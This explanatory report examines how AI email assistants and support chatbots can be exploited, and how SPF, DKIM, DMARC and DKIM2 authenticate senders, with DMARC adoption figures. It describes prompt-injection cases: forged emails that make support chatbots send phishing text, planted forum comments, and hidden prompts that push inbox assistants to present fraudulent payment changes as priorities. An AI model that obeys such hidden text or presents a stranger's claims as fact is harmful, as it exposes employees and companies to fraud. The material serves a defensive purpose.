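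The reverse can happen with scams, where the summary is accurate but the original message is false. That same month, Cam Wilson reported in the Australian publication Crikey that Apple's features were making scam messages look more legitimate by rewording them. Scam texts often contain small warning signs, such as odd spelling, a strange address or a clumsy greeting, which a summariser removes as clutter.

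Suppose the criminal sends Northgate a badly written email with no hidden text and no false name, and the assistant summarizes it as "Supplier's bank details have changed. Update before Friday's payment." The summary doesn't contradict the email, but it presents an unknown sender's claim to the employee as fact, in the assistant's clear prose. "An unfamiliar sender claims that a supplier's bank details have changed" would be about as short and much safer to act on.

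Asking an assistant to check a suspicious message can create the same problem. An employee might sensibly search the web for northgate-finance.example to see whether it belongs to Northgate. If the criminal has put up a convincing website there, and few other pages mention the domain, an AI-written answer such as Google's AI Overview could repeat the site's description of itself as if it were verified fact. The employee would then be more confident that the message was real.

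### A stranger's words from a company's real address

Companies increasingly let AI agents answer their support email, which gives attackers a way to send email from the company's own address. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, presented several such attacks in 2026 at DEF CON 34, a hackers' conference. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes a support chatbot at an unnamed company that could continue its conversations by email.

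De Ceukelaire forged the From address on an email to the chatbot so that it seemed to come from a customer. The email included a simple instruction about what the reply should say. The company's software accepted the email as the customer's, and the chatbot sent his phishing text to the customer from the company's support address.

The company's own system sent the message to the customer, so it would normally pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC, even though a stranger supplied the words. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say that the From line would look trusted, but they don't report the authentication results. They found that most of the services that email chat transcripts were open to some form of spoofing, but they don't say how many companies they tested. Together, the techniques in De Ceukelaire's talk, including this attack, earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws within a few weekends,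 so at least some companies considered them serious.

At Northgate, the criminal could pose as the employee in an email to a real supplier's support chatbot and get it to reply to the employee with new bank details. The employee's assistant could then correctly report that the reply had the supplier's display name and usual address and came from its authenticated domain, even though nobody at the supplier had written or approved it. The assistant can't detect the problem from the header, because the mistake happened inside the supplier's system before the reply went out. The supplier could prevent this by refusing mail with a forged sender address, or by not letting outsiders dictate what its chatbot sends.

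The same trick can work in the opposite direction, from customer to company. In another of De Ceukelaire's examples, an attacker emails a customer in the company's name and puts an instruction in the subject line. The customer's out-of-office reply repeats the subject line, so the company's support agent receives a genuine message from the customer's account containing a request the customer has never seen.

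A stranger can also influence what a support chatbot says to everyone. Many of these chatbots draw their answers from a company's website, and some don't distinguish official pages from visitors' comments. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a forum comment about a discount code that didn't exist. Once the chatbot's software had collected the page, the comment could appear in answers about discounts, cited like any other company document.

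### What criminals have tried

Evidence of real use is much thinner than the laboratory evidence, but it has been growing. In August 2025, *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) described a phishing campaign containing text that may have been meant for an AI system. The text was apparently aimed at automated security software that examines suspicious mail. Misleading a filter helps a scam reach the inbox, but it doesn't make an assistant present the criminal's words as its own.

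By October 2026, criminals were writing phishing emails for inbox assistants as well as for people. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised an analysis by Barracuda, an email security vendor. One email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. It gave the human reader a password-protected attachment and the password. It also contained a hidden prompt that could lead an assistant to describe the message as legitimate or urgent.

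Another of Barracuda's real-world examples resembles the Northgate case. An invoice email contained a hidden block telling the AI to add a false priority action, a change to a supplier's payment details. If that had worked, the employee would have seen the change among the day's tasks, with no sign that a stranger had put it there. In *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, Arntz (2026) pointed out that this turns the criminal's request into the assistant's own recommendation. He also imagined a reader who sensibly ignores a suspicious email and later sees it again in an inbox summary.

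Hidden text can work only if it reaches the model, which depends on how each assistant prepares an email. Some messages contain two complete versions, one formatted and one in plain text. A mail program normally shows the formatted one, but an assistant may read the other. Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint said in TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents* that the two versions had been completely different in some recent attacks. An assistant that read only what the user could see would avoid that problem, but the visible forged thread in Forcepoint's test would still have fooled it.

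This evidence shows attackers' intent more clearly than their success. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign it reported was, and neither Mascellino nor Arntz names an assistant that obeyed the hidden text or a victim who lost money. The same is true of the invoice campaign that Sublime Security observed two weeks later. No public account from Barracuda, Permiso, 0DIN or Intigriti documents a financial loss that began with an assistant repeating an attacker's words.

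That is limited reassurance, because such a loss would be easy to miss. An employee who paid a criminal after reading an assistant's summary would probably report a fraudulent email, and the case would look like any other business email compromise. To learn that the assistant had contributed, an investigator would need both the original email and a copy of the summary as the employee saw it.

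## What does email authentication prove about a sender?

When a message passes email authentication, the receiving server has good evidence that the owner of the domain in the From address authorised its use. That makes it much harder for a criminal to send mail as dana.reyes@northgate.example. Authentication doesn't identify who wrote the message, and the email sent under Dana Reyes's name from mailhost.example also passes.

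### Why anyone could write any From line

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. The sending server gives a return address, then the recipients' addresses, and then the message itself, with the From line near the top. The receiving server needs the recipients' addresses to deliver the message and the return address to report a problem. It doesn't need the From line for either job, and the original protocol gave it no way to check it.

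A rule that the two sender addresses must match would have blocked a lot of legitimate mail. Mailing lists resend other people's messages, and Northgate might pay an outside company to email payslips from a northgate.example address. A receiving server can't check whether that company has permission unless Northgate publishes that information.

SPF, DKIM and DMARC all use the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory in which computers look up domain names. Northgate controls the entries for northgate.example, and a criminal normally can't change them.

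### SPF lists the permitted servers

Suppose all of Northgate's mail leaves from servers with network addresses between 192.0.2.0 and 192.0.2.255. Northgate would publish this entry:

`northgate.example TXT "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/24 -all"`

The middle part gives the permitted range, and "-all" means that mail from any other address should fail. When a server connects, the receiver takes the domain in the delivery address, looks up that domain's SPF entry and checks whether it covers the connecting server's address.

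SPF checks the hidden delivery address, not the From address that people see. A criminal can use a delivery address at attacker.example, publish an SPF entry for that domain and pass the check every time.

An SPF result is also only as reliable as the domain owner's list of permitted servers. Herr and Levine write that many domain owners published extremely broad lists because receivers were lax about enforcing SPF in the past. If Northgate lists the servers of a mail service that thousands of other companies use, and that service doesn't police its customers, another customer might be able to send mail that passes as Northgate's. Herr and Levine also report that the group that revised DMARC had a "lively discussion" about dropping SPF from it entirely, but didn't reach agreement.

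### DKIM signs the message

DKIM uses a pair of cryptographic keys. Northgate keeps the private key on its mail server and publishes the public key in DNS, under a name such as `s1._domainkey.northgate.example`. Before sending a message, the server computes hashes (short fingerprints of data) of the body and of selected header fields, which must include the From line. It signs the hashes with the private key and adds the signature and the signing domain to the header.

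The receiving server fetches the public key, recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, someone with access to Northgate's private key signed the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts since. Unlike SPF, this test doesn't depend on which server delivered the message.

But the signing domain doesn't have to match the From address. A criminal can write Dana's address in the From line and sign the message as attacker.example, and the signature will still be valid. A message can also have several signatures from different domains.

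### DMARC ties the results to the From address

DMARC closes this gap by requiring a match, called alignment, between the domain in the From address and a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. Northgate publishes its policy in another DNS entry:

`_dmarc.northgate.example TXT "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@northgate.example"`

The receiving server takes the domain from the From address, finds this entry and compares the domains. Let $F$ be the domain in the From address, $S$ the delivery-address domain if it passed SPF, and $D_1, \dots, D_n$ the domains with valid DKIM signatures. If a DMARC entry exists for $F$, then

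$$\text{DMARC pass} \iff S \sim F \ \text{ or } \ D_i \sim F \text{ for some } i$$

where $\sim$ means "is aligned with". One aligned result is enough, so a message can fail SPF and still pass DMARC through its DKIM signature.

Domain owners can choose strict or relaxed alignment. Strict alignment requires identical domains. Relaxed alignment, the default, requires only that both domains belong to the same organisational domain, which is the highest domain under the same management. Under the relaxed rule, mail.northgate.example aligns with northgate.example, but northgate-finance.example doesn't.

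The owner uses the `p=` value in the entry to indicate how they view mail that fails. With `none`, the owner states no preference and usually just collects reports, which receivers send to the `rua` address. With `quarantine`, the owner considers failing mail suspicious, and with `reject`, the owner takes the failure as a clear sign that the use of the domain isn't valid. A domain is at enforcement when it and all its subdomains have a policy of `quarantine` or `reject`.

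All of these are requests. The receiving server's operator can deliver a message that fails or refuse one that passes.

### What the 2026 standard changed

An industry group that included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal developed the first widely used version of DMARC, which was published in 2015 as RFC 7489. RFC 7489 was informational and was not a product of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. Its replacement, RFC 9989, went through the IETF's process, and the RFC Editor (2026) announced it in May as a Proposed Standard.

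The basic test for a pass is the same, but Herr and Levine describe a new method for finding the organisational domain. Receivers used to rely on an outside list of endings such as .com and .co.uk, and different receivers could use different lists. In the new method, they look for DMARC entries at successively higher levels of the domain name, with a limit of eight DNS queries. Until everyone has switched, receivers using the old and new methods might get different results for the same message.

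The new version also drops a setting that let owners apply a policy to only a percentage of failing mail. Receivers had rarely applied it accurately except at 0 and 100 percent. Owners can instead set a testing flag to ask receivers to apply the next weaker policy. They can also now set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist, such as payments.northgate.example.

The most important change for a company like Northgate may be the advice about `p=reject`. Herr and Levine write that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish it. Owners who still want to should first spend at least a month at `none` and an equal time at `quarantine`, and compare the results. Herr and Levine also tell receivers not to reject a message solely because of a `reject` policy. A receiver with no other information must treat the failing message as if the policy were `quarantine`.

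### Three messages

Three emails to the Northgate employee show how these rules work. In all three, Northgate has published the entries above, and the other domains have set up SPF and DKIM correctly.

The first is a plain forgery that a criminal sent from a server at attacker.example, with Dana's real address in the From line. The second is the original Dana Reyes message. The third is a genuine message that Dana wrote to a mailing list for finance staff at lists.example. The list's software added a tag to the subject and a footer to the body before sending the message to subscribers, including the employee.

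| | Forged From address | Dana Reyes display name | Dana's message through a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| From address | dana.reyes@northgate.example | billing@mailhost.example | dana.reyes@northgate.example |
| Domain of delivery address | attacker.example | mailhost.example | lists.example |
| SPF | Pass for attacker.example | Pass for mailhost.example | Pass for lists.example |
| SPF pass aligned? | No | Yes | No |
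| DKIM | Pass for attacker.example | Pass for mailhost.example | Fail for northgate.example, pass for lists.example |
| DKIM pass aligned? | No | Yes | No |
| DMARC | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Policy for failing mail | Northgate's, reject | Not needed | Northgate's, reject |
| Did Dana write it? | No | No | Yes |

The forgery passes SPF and DKIM but fails DMARC, so an assistant that reported "this email passed SPF and DKIM" would be accurate but badly misleading. The Dana Reyes message passes all three checks, so Northgate's policy does not apply.

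Dana's genuine message fails because the list changed the text that Northgate's server had signed. SPF doesn't help, because the list uses its own delivery address. As with the forgery, the only passes are for an outside domain. The one difference is the broken Northgate signature, which a criminal could reproduce by copying a signature from any old Northgate email. To deliver the third message and refuse the first, the receiving server needs some other reason to trust lists.example.

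An assistant that treated every pass as genuine and every failure as fake would be wrong about two of these three messages.

### What a pass leaves open

A message can pass DMARC even if the domain's owner never authorized it. Suppose Northgate lets a marketing agency control the DNS entries for events.northgate.example. Under relaxed alignment, anyone who gains control of those entries can send mail as dana.reyes@northgate.example and pass. Herr and Levine recommend that owners be careful about delegating subdomains, or choose strict alignment. They also warn that an attacker who can forge DNS responses can make mail appear aligned when it isn't. Both attacks are much harder than opening an account at mailhost.example.

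Most deceptions exploit what an authentication result doesn't cover, while the result itself remains correct. Veit and colleagues list 13 ways to mislead people about an email's sender, and DMARC directly addresses only one, forging the From address itself. In most of the others, the criminal uses an address at a domain they control, so the email can pass DMARC for that domain. They can put Northgate's domain before the @ sign, as in northgate.example@attacker.example, or use it as a subdomain, as in dana@northgate.example.attacker.example. They can also register the company's name under a different ending or replace one letter with a near-identical Cyrillic one.

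Another method on the list uses a trusted company's own mail system. Many file-sharing services let users add a note when they share a document. A criminal can put a phishing link in the note, and the service will send it from its real domain in an ordinary notification. De Ceukelaire got a similar result by tricking a support chatbot, but here the criminal only needs to fill in a form.

No domain check can detect a compromised account either, because Northgate's server signs every message sent from Dana's mailbox. The S/MIME standard lets individuals sign their own mail, but Herr and Levine explain that it is common only in certain sectors, such as government, partly because everyone's keys are hard to distribute. Even a personal signature wouldn't help if the criminal had the key as well as the mailbox.

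#### Replayed mail

A criminal can also reuse a message that a domain has already signed. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) defines DKIM replay as an attack in which third-party systems send messages with valid signatures and malicious content at scale. In a typical case, the criminal opens an account with a respected mail provider and sends one message to themselves. The provider signs it, and the criminal sends identical copies to thousands of people from other servers.

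Re-sent copies of a signed message pass DMARC because the DKIM signature covers the message but not the delivery details. SPF won't align on the copies, but the DKIM signature still does. The IETF's *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (2026) lists the lack of a link between the message and its delivery details among the original standard's limitations.

A criminal could defraud Northgate with a single replayed message. Suppose Dana once emailed a colleague, "Please use the account below for this supplier from now on," and a criminal now controls that account. If the criminal has a copy of the email, they can resend it unchanged to the employee. If Northgate still publishes the old key, the message would pass as northgate.example. The address is real and Dana did write the words, but to someone else at another time.

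#### Text inside the body

A valid DKIM signature shows that the body hasn't changed since the domain signed it. In the forged thread described earlier, mailhost.example signs the whole body, including the invented email from Dana, so the signature proves only that the false quotation arrived unchanged. DMARC adds nothing here because its checks don't cover the body.

An email's visible text can change after delivery. Some mail programs load styling instructions from the web when they display an email, and those instructions can hide some passages and show others. Veit and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a trusted person a harmless-looking message and persuades them to forward it. The attacker then changes the styling, and the final recipient sees different text under the trusted person's name. The attack can work even if the trusted person signed the forwarded email with S/MIME,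 because the signature covers the link to the styling but not the styling itself.

An assistant that reads the underlying text might find both versions. It would then have to work out which one the forwarder saw, and the email doesn't record that.

### Where the receiving server records its verdict

After these checks, Northgate's server can add a line like this one to the header of the Dana Reyes message:

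`Authentication-Results: mx.northgate.example; spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=mailhost.example; dkim=pass header.d=mailhost.example; dmarc=pass header.from=mailhost.example`

The first name in this line identifies the server that did the checking. Each result comes with the domain it applies to, and "pass" is almost useless without that domain. Software that kept only `dmarc=pass` and put it beside the name Dana Reyes would give the employee false assurance, even though all the data it showed was accurate.

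Besides pass and fail, a DMARC check can return `none`, which means that the domain in the From address has no DMARC entry, or one of two error codes for temporary and permanent problems with the check. An assistant shouldn't present any of these as a failure. It also shouldn't draw any conclusion from a missing DMARC result line, because Herr and Levine recommend that receivers add one, especially when they deliver mail that failed, but don't require it.

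If Northgate's server didn't remove incoming Authentication-Results headers that bear its own name, the criminal could add a forged one to the Dana Reyes message. It would list `mx.northgate.example` as the checking server and `dmarc=pass header.from=northgate.example` as the result. The assistant could then receive two contradictory results that both appear to come from Northgate's server.

Lines with other servers' names can legitimately remain. For example, the mailing list's server might have recorded that Dana's message passed as northgate.example when it reached the list. That record may well be accurate, but the criminal can set up a server at attacker.example and have it record the same thing. The employee's software has no basis for relying on either line unless someone at Northgate has decided to trust the server that wrote it.

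A connector that uses the line therefore needs to know the name of the employee's own receiving server, take the line from the header, and keep it separate from the rest of the message. If the connector passes the header and body to the model as one block of text, the criminal can put a fake verdict in the body, much as they can forge a whole record.

### When two programs read the same message differently

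The verdict protects people only if the program that checks a message and the program that displays it agree on what the From address is. Suppose a criminal sends a message with two From lines:

`From: dana.reyes@northgate.example`

`From: billing@mailhost.example`

A valid email has only one From line. But if the receiving server accepts this message and checks the second line, it records a pass for mailhost.example. If the employee's mail program then displays the first line, the employee sees Dana's address on a message that passed. This can happen even if neither program makes an obvious mistake on its own.

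Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020), in *Composition Kills*, used disagreements of this kind to bypass authentication at popular mail providers and in popular mail programs. Some of their attacks started with a properly signed message. When a message has several From lines, DKIM checks the last one, so an attacker could add another above it without necessarily breaking the signature. Some programs would then display the added line. These results are six years old and don't show which products are vulnerable today.

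In the 2026 DMARC standard, Herr and Levine still warn that attackers can escape DMARC checks by using several From domains, because the standard does not cover such messages. They tell receivers to recognise these messages as possible threats. A single From line can also contain two addresses and be technically valid, so they recommend checking every domain and applying the strictest policy among the domains that fail. An attacker could then list a huge number of domains to overload the server, so the receiver may have to stop at some limit and leave the check incomplete.

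An assistant's connector is another program in this sequence, and it has to extract the sender from the message again, perhaps with a different library than the mail server's. If a message has two From lines, and the server checks the second while the connector keeps the first, the assistant could report a genuine pass for an address that the server never checked. The developer can avoid this by having the connector take the domain from the server's verdict and name no sender when the From address doesn't match it.

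### Forwarded mail and the ARC experiment

Automatic forwarding, like mailing lists, can cause false failures. Many people have old addresses, such as one from their university, that forward mail to their current inbox. The forwarding server isn't on the original sender's SPF list, so SPF fails unless the forwarder substitutes its own delivery address. Even then, the domain SPF checks doesn't match the one in the From line, so the result doesn't count toward DMARC. DKIM usually survives simple forwarding, and the message still passes DMARC. If the forwarder changes the text, DKIM fails too, and the message fails DMARC.

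Mailing lists have adapted by changing the From line. Herr and Levine report that all mailing-list software has adopted some workaround of this kind since large consumer mail services began publishing `p=reject` about ten years ago. Some lists substitute their own address, while others build a new one from the author's, turning bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The message then passes DMARC for the list's domain.

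After the list replaces Dana's address with its own, her name typically remains only in the display name, perhaps as "Dana Reyes via Finance List". The genuine message then has the same structure as the criminal's, with Dana's name beside an outside address that passes every check. Trusting display names would let the criminal impersonate Dana again, but a rule that ignores them would stop the assistant from naming her as the author of her own message.

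The Authenticated Received Chain, or ARC, was an attempt to avoid such workarounds. Each server that handled a message recorded its authentication results on arrival and signed that record. The record could then show the employee's server that Dana's message had passed authentication as northgate.example before the list changed it.

*Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) concluded that the ARC experiment was over after about ten years. ARC's signatures worked, but they showed only who had made a statement about a message, and a dishonest forwarder could easily sign a false one. Receivers needed to know which forwarders to trust, and nobody managed to build a reputation system that covered the whole internet. Some receivers kept lists of approved forwarders, which worked only between known partners. ARC also didn't record what a forwarder had changed.

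Not everyone agreed that the DMARC working group should retire ARC. In an email discussion in early 2026, a participant named Seth reported evidence of strong adoption and argued that the specification of a successor, such as DKIM2, should be what makes ARC obsolete. Adams and Levine published their proposal in April as a working-group draft, set to expire on October 24. As a draft, it could recommend that operators stop relying on ARC, but it didn't change ARC's official status.

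### What DKIM2 would add

DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM, would record a message's route and the changes made along the way. In the proposal by Clayton and colleagues at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, each signature would include the delivery address, the recipient's address and hashes of the message.

For Dana's message to the list, Northgate's server would sign the original and record the list as its recipient. The list's server would add the subject tag and footer, along with a "recipe" for undoing both changes. It would then sign the new version and record the employee as the recipient. The employee's server would check the list's signature, use the recipe to recover Dana's original, and check Northgate's signature on the original. The list could leave Dana's address in the From line because Northgate's signature would match it.

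The recipe would be especially useful for attribution because software could use it to separate the text Northgate signed from the footer the list added. Neither DKIM nor ARC makes this possible. The recipe wouldn't help with a message Dana forwards by hand, because her mail program creates a new email and Northgate signs all of it, including whatever she copied from someone else.

DKIM2 would also make replay harder. If a criminal resent Dana's old email to the employee, the recipient wouldn't match the one in the signature. The criminal could receive the message at their own address and forward it with an extra signature, but then their domain would appear in the chain. Mailing lists would mark messages they send to several people, to help receivers tell them from replays. A From line with more than one address could never pass full verification, which would remove one source of disagreement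 between programs.

Under DKIM2, a forwarder that can't describe its changes to a message body may say so. The message then isn't fully verified, and the receiving operator decides what to do with it. Like DKIM, DKIM2 ties a message to a domain, so mail from Dana's compromised account would pass, as would the original Dana Reyes message from mailhost.example.

On November 1, 2026, DKIM2 was still a working-group draft (version 09). *DKIM2 BCP* (Herr, 2026), a companion draft from June, advises senders to sign outgoing mail with both DKIM and DKIM2, so receivers would probably have to handle both for some time. For now, an assistant that reports an authenticated domain has to rely on SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and on whatever policy the domain's owner has published.

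## Why is email authentication still enforced so unevenly?

An assistant can report an authenticated domain only if the domain's owner has set up authentication. In recent counts, 30% to 58% of domains have a DMARC record, depending on which domains are included, and in most counts fewer than half of those have an enforcement policy. The owner has to do the work and risks losing genuine mail, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise receive forgeries. The largest mailbox providers now push owners to publish a record, but they accept one that only monitors.

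### From voluntary standards to mailbox rules

DKIM's core specification dates from 2011 and SPF's current one from 2014. DMARC's developers introduced it in 2012, three years before RFC 7489 was published. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) found SPF records on 56.5% of 12 million domains. DMARC spread much more slowly, with adoption below 5% before 2019 according to measurements cited in *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues).

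The US government's 2017 order to federal agencies was an early exception to this voluntary approach. Google and Yahoo followed in October 2023, when they announced rules for anyone who sends their users 5,000 or more messages a day. Gmail's rules took effect in February 2024.

Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, and at least one must align with the From address. They also need a DMARC record, but Google and Yahoo both accept `p=none`. Gmail may delay or reject a message that isn't authenticated or aligned, or put it in the spam folder. The only penalty Google lists for a missing DMARC record is that it won't help the sender with delivery problems, though the same page includes an error code for slowing such mail down. Google began enforcing its rules more strictly in November 2025.

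Microsoft introduced nearly identical conditions for Outlook.com and its other consumer services in May 2025. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* gives a `p=none` record as its example of what to publish. Microsoft first planned to send failing mail to the junk folder but then decided to reject it, according to Red Sift's *Microsoft announces new email requirements for bulk senders*. But Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still says that failing mail is sent to junk first and rejected if the problem continues.

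These rules don't cover mail to an employee like the one at Northgate. Google's rules apply to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts, not Workspace accounts. According to a reply under Microsoft's announcement of the Outlook rules, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, Microsoft left out business customers because they have "complex mail flows that can break DMARC."

### Why the adoption figures disagree

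Länge and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, who don't sell DMARC services, scanned the same 100,000 domains from Tranco, a public ranking of popular domains, every day from April to December 2025. At the start, 55.0% had a valid DMARC record, but 51.2% of those records gave recipients no protection, usually because the owner had chosen `none` for the domain or its subdomains. Only 13.1% of all the domains had the setup the researchers recommend, a full `reject` policy with an address for reports, and by December that share had risen to 14.8%.

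Most of the larger or more recent counts come from companies that sell DMARC services. They include *The State of DMARC 2026* by Chenard (2026), who runs one such company, Palisade; DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026); and EasyDMARC (2026). In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin, who works for an email marketing firm, uses DNS data that a university-led project collects.

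| Count | Domains | Have a DMARC record | At enforcement, among those with a record | At enforcement, among all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.0% | 47.0% | 25.8% |
| Chenard, August 2026 | Top 100,000 | 58.1% | 64.0% | 37.2% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Top 1 million | 45.8% | 46.9% | 21.5% |
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | Top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 43.9% | 22.9% |
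| DMARCguard, February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

The last two columns explain most of the apparent conflict. EasyDMARC's 22.9% is the enforcement rate among all domains, while DMARCguard's 42.0% is the rate among domains with a record. Among domains with a record, the two companies' rates are within two points of each other. Their rates for all domains differ mainly because DMARCguard's list includes millions of less popular domains, most of which have no record. Valimail's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) also reports 42%, but that is apparently a share of all the domains it checked in 12 industries.

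The two counts of the top 100,000 are harder to reconcile. Länge and colleagues used a stricter definition, which excludes domains with unprotected subdomains and most domains whose owners apply the policy to only some of their mail. In Chenard's data, such cases make up at most about 7% of domains with a record, so they can't explain the whole 17-point gap. Growth in enforcement probably explains some of the rest. The share of domains with `p=reject`, regardless of other settings, is 16.1% in the university's sample and 20.7% in Chenard's, 16 months later. The lists also contain different domains. The university researchers found less enforcement than the company did, even though the company sells DMARC services and so has a reason to make the problem look large.

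EasyDMARC found higher adoption among 1.8 million domains than Berezin found among one million. Adoption normally falls as a list gets longer, so the two probably chose or counted domains differently.

### The gap between famous and ordinary domains

Chenard's figures show how steeply adoption and enforcement fall with popularity.

| Popularity rank | Have a DMARC record | At enforcement, among those with a record |
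|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 72.3% | 83.4% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 66.1% | 73.5% |
| 40,001–50,000 | 59.2% | 64.1% |
| 90,001–100,000 | 47.3% | 57.4% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that about 60% of the top thousand domains enforce authentication, compared with 27% of the last ten thousand. The same pattern appears among companies. EasyDMARC found that over 80% of Fortune 500 companies enforce it, while more than half of the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing American firms, still only monitor.

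Northgate's suppliers are probably in the lower half of such a list. Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, checked 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations and found that 60% had no enforced DMARC policy. Businesses in that sector exchange payment details by email, so they have a lot to lose from a forged message.

Some domains without a record don't use email. Among domains set up to receive mail, Chenard found that 74.1% had a record, but only 62.8% of those were at enforcement. Leaving out domains that don't use email therefore makes the adoption rate look higher, but not the enforcement rate.

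### The owner pays and the recipient benefits

Suppose a criminal forges Dana's address in an email to one of Northgate's customers. The customer may lose money, but only Northgate can publish a policy asking the customer's mail server to refuse the forgery. Northgate has some reason to do so, since forgeries can damage its reputation and fool its own staff. But it has to do all the work of setting up the policy and gets only part of the benefit.

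Chenard points out in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* that domain owners still have to publish the DMARC policy themselves, even if they pay for a good mail service. He estimates that 89.4% of domains with mail on Microsoft 365 have a DMARC record, after adjusting for popularity, but only 68.3% of those are at enforcement.

If incentives explain the gap, domain owners should do more when inaction has consequences for them, but only enough to avoid those consequences. That is roughly what happened after Google and Yahoo introduced their rules. Berezin sees a jump in DMARC records around that time but no lasting rise in the enforced share, which fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days to mid-July 2026. The share can fall without owners weakening their policies, because new records at `none` also lower it.

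The high rates at famous companies fit this explanation too, because a forger can do more damage to a well-known brand. But those companies also have larger security teams, and the counts don't show how much each factor contributes.

Under a standard called BIMI, mail providers can also reward a domain at enforcement by displaying its logo beside its messages. Chenard found that 87.3% of eligible domains hadn't published a BIMI record, so the logo can't be why most of them chose enforcement.

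Warning owners about their weaknesses may not achieve much either. In March 2026, Vallet and Monnier sent private reports covering 43 of the domains they had checked. By November, 52% of the serious problems were gone at organisations that got a report, compared with 54% at the others. But the groups were small, and the problems were things like exposed databases, so this is only indirect evidence about DMARC.

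### Strict policies can lose genuine mail

In *BOD 18-01*, its page on the federal order, the US cybersecurity agency CISA acknowledges that email authentication can block genuine mail, especially mail sent through mailing lists or forwarded automatically. Given Herr and Levine's advice on mailing lists, a domain owner who chooses a weaker policy than `reject` may have made a sensible decision.

If fear of losing mail holds owners back, domains with no mail to lose should enforce more often. Chenard's data support this. Among domains with a DMARC record, about 80% of those that don't receive mail enforce it, compared with 63% of those that receive mail. The comparison is imperfect because a domain can send mail without receiving any, but the difference is large.

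Länge and colleagues also found that some owners backed away from enforcement. In their daily scans, 185 domains went from no record to a quarantine policy and back to no record. Their explanation, "probably" too many false positives, is a guess, and their category for domains without a record includes some they couldn't reach. Domains that kept a record but weakened it are better evidence of retreat. On the most common paths, 244 domains went from enforcement back to monitoring with reports, while 1,871 moved the other way. Most owners who try enforcement seem to keep it, at least for a few months, though these may be the owners who prepared best.

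Small operators have other reasons to be cautious. A reader who runs mail servers for his family told Berezin that Google and Microsoft already block or junk some of his messages, and he feared that a quarantine policy would make this worse. Berezin replied that the risk was smaller than it seemed, except for mailing lists. In a comment on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a larger sender reported that Outlook.com had been blocking its business-critical mail for days, even though the sender believed that the mail passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

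### Senders the owner has forgotten

Before Northgate can safely publish `p=reject`, someone has to find every service that sends mail from its domain. These might include the payroll company, the invoicing tool and a survey service that one department signed up for years ago. If nobody sets up authentication for the survey service, its messages will fail DMARC checks. EasyDMARC blames this kind of complexity for slow progress at fast-growing companies.

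SPF records offer some independent evidence. A receiving server may make only ten further DNS lookups when it checks an SPF record, and each outside service usually adds at least one. Chenard found that 2.6% of SPF records in the top 100,000 domains exceed the limit, and DMARCguard found 4.8% in its much longer list. Checking those records returns an error instead of a pass, so an owner can break SPF for the whole domain by adding one more service.

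Domain owners can use DMARC reports to find forgotten senders and learn how a policy would affect their mail, but 20.5% of the domains with a DMARC record in Chenard's count list no address for receiving the reports. In DMARCguard's larger scan, the figure is 46.5%.

Reports seem to help, but they aren't enough. In Chenard's data, 70% of domains that collect reports are at enforcement, compared with 42% of those that don't. Careful owners are more likely to do both, so the reports may not be the cause. Länge and colleagues followed 19,625 domains that started out monitoring with reports. Eight months later, only about 11% had reached the recommended `reject` setup or a quarantine-level policy with reports. The other owners may have found problems they couldn't fix, or nobody may have read the reports, but DNS records can't show which.

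### A record that satisfies the rule

The most common DMARC record among the top million domains is `v=DMARC1; p=none;`. Berezin found it on 58,064 domains, and on another 32,682 without the final semicolon. The two versions make up about 37% of the records he counts as not enforcing. They include no address for reports, so they are useless even as a first step toward enforcement, but they do satisfy the part of Google's and Microsoft's rules that requires a record.

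New adopters behave in much the same way. Of the 4,069 domains that Länge and colleagues saw adopt DMARC, 31% began with a record that offered neither protection nor reports. The only advantage the researchers could find in such a record is that it may meet a mailbox provider's requirements. They didn't ask any domain owners why they chose it.

The provider rules have probably achieved more than these records show. Bulk senders must also authenticate and align their messages, whatever policy the domain owner publishes. A newsletter from a domain at `p=none` can therefore pass DMARC, and an assistant could use that result. But the rules don't require the owner to ask receivers to refuse forgeries.

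### When the government required enforcement

In 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to go beyond monitoring. It gave them 90 days to publish a DMARC record and one year to reach `p=reject`. Agencies had to submit a plan, report on their progress every month and accept scans of their domains.

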